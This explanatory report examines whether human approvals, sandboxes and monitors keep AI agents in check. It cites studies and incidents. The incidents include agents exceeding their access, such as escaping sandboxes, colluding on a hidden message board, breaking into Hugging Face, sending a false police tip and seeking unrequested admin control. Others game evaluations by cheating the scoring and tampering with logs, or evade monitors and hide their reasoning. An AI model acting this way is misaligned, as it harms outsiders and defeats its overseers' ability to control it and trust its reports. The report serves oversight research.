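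Users give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for newer users, according to jc-aiwiki, a set of online notes on the same study. They relied less on approving actions in advance and more on stepping in while the agent ran, which in Baum and Laux's terms replaces a gate with a switch.

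A stop switch works only if someone is watching the agent. The median turn in Claude Code lasted 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the very longest turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch for that long. The figures also don't show whether users' growing trust was deserved or was automation bias.

Many users have also loosened the checkpoints themselves. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands through, often one broad enough to cover practically anything. An organisation that relies on checkpoints should therefore find out whether its staff can switch them off.

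### A test of 1,053 reviewers

To measure how many bad requests get through, Anthropic ran a study that inserted requests it knew were bad. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it had no effect.

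Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. Testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent.

About 17 per cent of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The difference still fits what IMDA and NIST say about tired reviewers.

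The 17 per cent is the more worrying figure, because those testers were not yet tired. The guidance's main remedy for fatigue is to send people fewer requests. On these numbers, people might then catch three times the share of dangerous commands and still miss five out of six.

A company's own reviewers might do better, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and some may not have known enough to recognise the danger. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated should be more careful than usual. The study cannot separate ignorance from fatigue or automation bias, so it is little help in choosing between better training and a lighter workload. It is also a single study by a company with a product to promote.

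The AEPD suggests having two people check decisions that greatly affect people's rights. If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests, together they would catch about 25 per cent, so adding a second reviewer would not make up for giving the first too little time or information.

Organisations could use the study's method to measure how often their reviewers notice fake requests, by occasionally adding a harmless one to the queue. Override rates and response times cannot measure this.

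Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those under the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to the groups and a model did the grading. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

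### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent was supposed to be isolated in its own sandbox, but about 1,200 had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

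Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a post that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

Isolation and separation between agents were both in place in this case, but neither was effective. Whatever monitoring OpenAI had did not stop the effort for days. An approval checkpoint would probably have made little difference, because it covers only actions submitted to it, and an agent that has found a way around its sandbox can act without requesting approval.

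Two months earlier, the six cyber agencies had recommended isolating agents, but a developer could have nominally followed that advice and still had this incident. Their advice to look for loopholes before use was more relevant. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA were more relevant still, because they deal directly with network connections and communication between agents. Working controls of that kind would probably have prevented the break-in or ended it sooner. But the agents were being tested on their ability to defeat security controls, so a developer could not be sure that new controls would stop them.

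The incident also weakens the case for letting several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, since hundreds of these agents cooperated to cheat despite the barriers between them. However, they all had the same goal, and reviewer agents with a different task and no stake in the result might behave better.

For the independent investigation, three people worked at OpenAI over a total of only six days. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the incident.

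### Sandboxes with an open door

Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, in their case because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, each in a different evaluation, in which the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access but were actually connected. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations.

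The recommended limit was written in the instructions, but the network did not enforce it. Following IMDA's advice to test whether a block works would very likely have prevented these incidents. For example, before each run, a script could try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it succeeded.

Finding the incidents afterwards was harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Few deployers could search on that scale, which is a good reason to put more effort into limits that block an action when an agent attempts it.

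The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately did not apply least privilege in a cyber test. It gave its agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Restricting the agent to a short list of permitted addresses could have kept it away from outsiders, but would have made the test somewhat less realistic.

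AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes as tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations. Similarly, Anthropic's software now blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

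Anthropic also checked recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its standard sandbox to reach something off limits. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. This is fairly good evidence that sandboxes work, provided someone checks how they are set up.

### Unintended actions on real websites

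On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, or got round limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

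Most of these were cases of what Anthropic calls "persistence", where a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction when it should stop, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. That the models worked around some of their restrictions supports IMDA's preference for limits that hold whatever the model does. Deployers can test for this themselves by giving the agent a task it can't finish within its permissions and seeing whether it stops.

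The best-known case involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip, writing that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

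A list of forbidden actions will always be incomplete. Following IMDA's guidance would probably have prevented this incident, because it includes sending messages among the irreversible actions that should wait for approval. A reviewer would have had a good chance of spotting the problem, since a language model can't have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. Software that let the agent read pages but not submit anything would have been more reliable.

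Monitoring failed as well. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert, but that helps only when there is an alert. The only safeguard that worked was the receiving website's, which had marked the tip as spam and so kept it from reaching investigators. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

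### What monitoring software misses

Developers commonly have one language model monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning, or both. IMDA, the AEPD and the six cyber agencies all recommend some version of this. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

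The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed about 16 per cent of the time. The model AISI tested was an unreleased version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so a stronger sandbox makes escape harder and also helps the monitor detect it.

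These results look much worse than the 89 per cent that Anthropic's automated check achieved, but the two tests measured different things. Anthropic used obviously dangerous commands that nobody was trying to hide, while the models in AISI's test had been told to escape. Monitoring software seems good at catching mistakes but less dependable against an agent that is trying to escape.

Reading an agent's reasoning is also becoming less informative. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave a subject out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

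The six agencies recommend comparing an agent's stated intentions with its actions. This still makes sense, but an explanation that shows no problem is now weaker evidence that there is none. Pre-release tests have a similar weakness. In 96 per cent of the runs in one such test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, so its good behaviour there is harder to rely on when deciding whether to widen the model's access.

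AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. By December, some of the properties AISI researchers had been tracking were weakening faster than they had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

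### How far this applies to ordinary deployers

Most of these incidents happened in settings unlike the offices and shops that the guidance mainly addresses. Developers test their strongest models, often with safeguards off, and sometimes ask them to carry out attacks. A refund agent that can reach only one database and one payment service has far fewer ways to go wrong. AISI's figure of nine runs out of 43 therefore doesn't measure how often a typical business agent fails.

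The false police tip is harder to dismiss because it came from a small model doing routine tasks on web pages, under the kind of written instructions that many companies would think sufficient. A deployer could easily make the same mistake and would probably take longer to discover it.

Successful safeguards also get less attention than failures. Anthropic describes three harmful actions that its automated check stopped inside the company, and these became public only because Anthropic wanted to promote the check. When an upload failed, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public website. In another case, it began shutting down about 2,000 running units of software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. When someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to get full administrative control.

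At the software company Gusto, about 10 per cent of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. The number of those actions that were dangerous is unknown, so the figure does not measure how much harm the blocks prevented or how much legitimate work they interrupted.

Public incidents are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often the measures succeed. They are better evidence of how the measures fail. In several of these cases, the developer already had some form of the recommended safeguard, so a company that adopts the same measures without testing them may be no better protected.

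Take-up is hard to measure because most of the guidance is voluntary and organisations do not have to report whether they follow it. IMDA's case studies show that some companies apply its recommendations, but those companies chose to take part and had practices to describe. The Claude Code settings indirectly measure practice among users of one product, but do not show how many organisations follow any particular guidance document. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off, which suggests that a policy requiring approval may not describe what staff actually do.
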